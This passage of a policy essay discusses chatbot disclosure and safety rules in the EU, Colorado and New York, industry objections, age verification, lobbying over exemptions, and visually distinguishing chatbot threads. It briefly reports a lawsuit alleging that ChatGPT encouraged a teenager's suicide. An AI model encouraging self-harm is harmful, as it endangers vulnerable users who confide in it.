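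The Commission says the European notice should also help people avoid relying too much on AI and adjust how far they trust it. The experiments on persuasion give little support for this, since an AI label did not make political arguments less convincing. Quoting the chatbot's instructions did, cutting its persuasive effect roughly in half. The guidelines come closer to disclosing instructions when they say that AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking or negotiating for someone, should disclose on whose behalf they are acting. It is useful for a customer to learn that a travel adviser works for one airline, even if the adviser was obviously a machine, though knowing its instructions would be more informative.

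### The case for narrower duties

Businesses object to the cost and the timetable. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asks Colorado, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, to allow at least twelve months after publishing its final rules. The state has promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and has not estimated what compliance will cost. The comments concern a separate Colorado law on automated decisions, so they are little help in estimating the cost of a chatbot notice. A line of text must cost very little, but checking ages, monitoring every message for flattery and keeping records of safeguards could be expensive for a small company.

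Free speech is a stronger objection to New York's law than to a required notice, because making a company state a plain fact about its product is usually easier to defend than forbidding software to express opinions. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, says the law's vague wording raises First Amendment concerns, according to Brinsa. The group also says companies may restrict tutoring and homework tools to be safe. Sepe (2026), in *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379*, makes a similar complaint for another industry association and wants the bill to protect children under 13 instead of everyone under 18, so that teenagers would not lose access to information.

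Protecting minors also affects adults. In New York, a company must check that users are not minors before offering them the restricted features, and it can't take their word for it. The law requires a choice of methods, including one that doesn't need government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. Even so, an age check may put off adults who confide in a companion because nobody knows who they are.

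A broad ban on warmth would also remove its benefits. Ho and colleagues found that talking about feelings helped people even if they believed their partner was a chatbot. A lonely fifteen-year-old might benefit too from a chatbot that asks how the day went. New York's law may forbid that question unless the teenager mentions feelings first. Supporters can answer that the harms are far worse than the loss of a friendly question, and parents have sued OpenAI alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicide. But New York separately bans encouragement of self-harm, so that danger does not by itself justify the clause on emotional questions.

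Some states have already narrowed their disclosure requirements. Utah did so in 2025 and protected companies that follow recognised compliance frameworks, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).

### Who writes the rules

McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that companies have tried to write chatbot safety rules that exempt some of their main products. If a law's definitions cover only chatbots that sustain a relationship, a company can argue that the law doesn't apply to its general assistant, even if some people use the assistant as a friend.

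Campaigners also help draft the bills. Senator Kristen Gonzalez worked on New York's bill with the attorney general's office and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*. In Colorado, parents want a stronger law. Wilson (2026) reports in *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado* that they object to phrases such as "reasonable measures" and "technically feasible measures", which they think give companies too much discretion.

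An exemption can be reasonable even if industry was involved. A chatbot that can only report the status of a parcel is unlikely to become anyone's companion, so requiring it to check ages would make no sense. But customers can mistake it for a person, so lawmakers could exempt such chatbots from the expensive duties and still require a notice, which costs little.

### Making chatbot threads look different

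Most of these rules add words to a window that otherwise looks like any other chat. A messaging app could also change the design by showing every chatbot's messages in a colour that no person's messages have, keeping chatbots in a separate list, or leaving out the typing dots.

The European Commission already suggests permanent icons and coloured frames alongside a written notice, and recommends that companies use the same symbols across their services. Colorado's proposed rules require the permanent notice for minors to be distinct from the conversation. Neither text requires chatbot threads as a whole to look different from human ones.

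A difference in colour has some advantages over a written disclosure. Users can see it without reading, it is there each time they open the thread, and it doesn't interrupt a personal conversation. It would be most useful in an app such as Messenger, where chatbots and friends appear in the same list. If the familiar look of the chat window triggers texting habits, a different colour might also make those habits less automatic, though this is a guess.

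People would have to learn what the colour means, and someone with dementia might not. Colour alone would also fail people who can't see it, so the written notice would have to stay. Users would probably get used to the colour, as they do to banners, but they could still remember what it means, just as drivers stop at red lights while hardly thinking about the colour.

Another difficulty is that European law makes the company that provides the chatbot responsible for disclosure, while only the owner of a messaging app can give all chatbots in it the same appearance. The owner would also need to know which accounts are chatbots, and fraudsters will not disclose theirs. The owner could require businesses to register their chatbots and remove accounts that break the rule, but some unregistered chatbots would get through, and their messages would appear in the colour that users had learned to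 associate with people.
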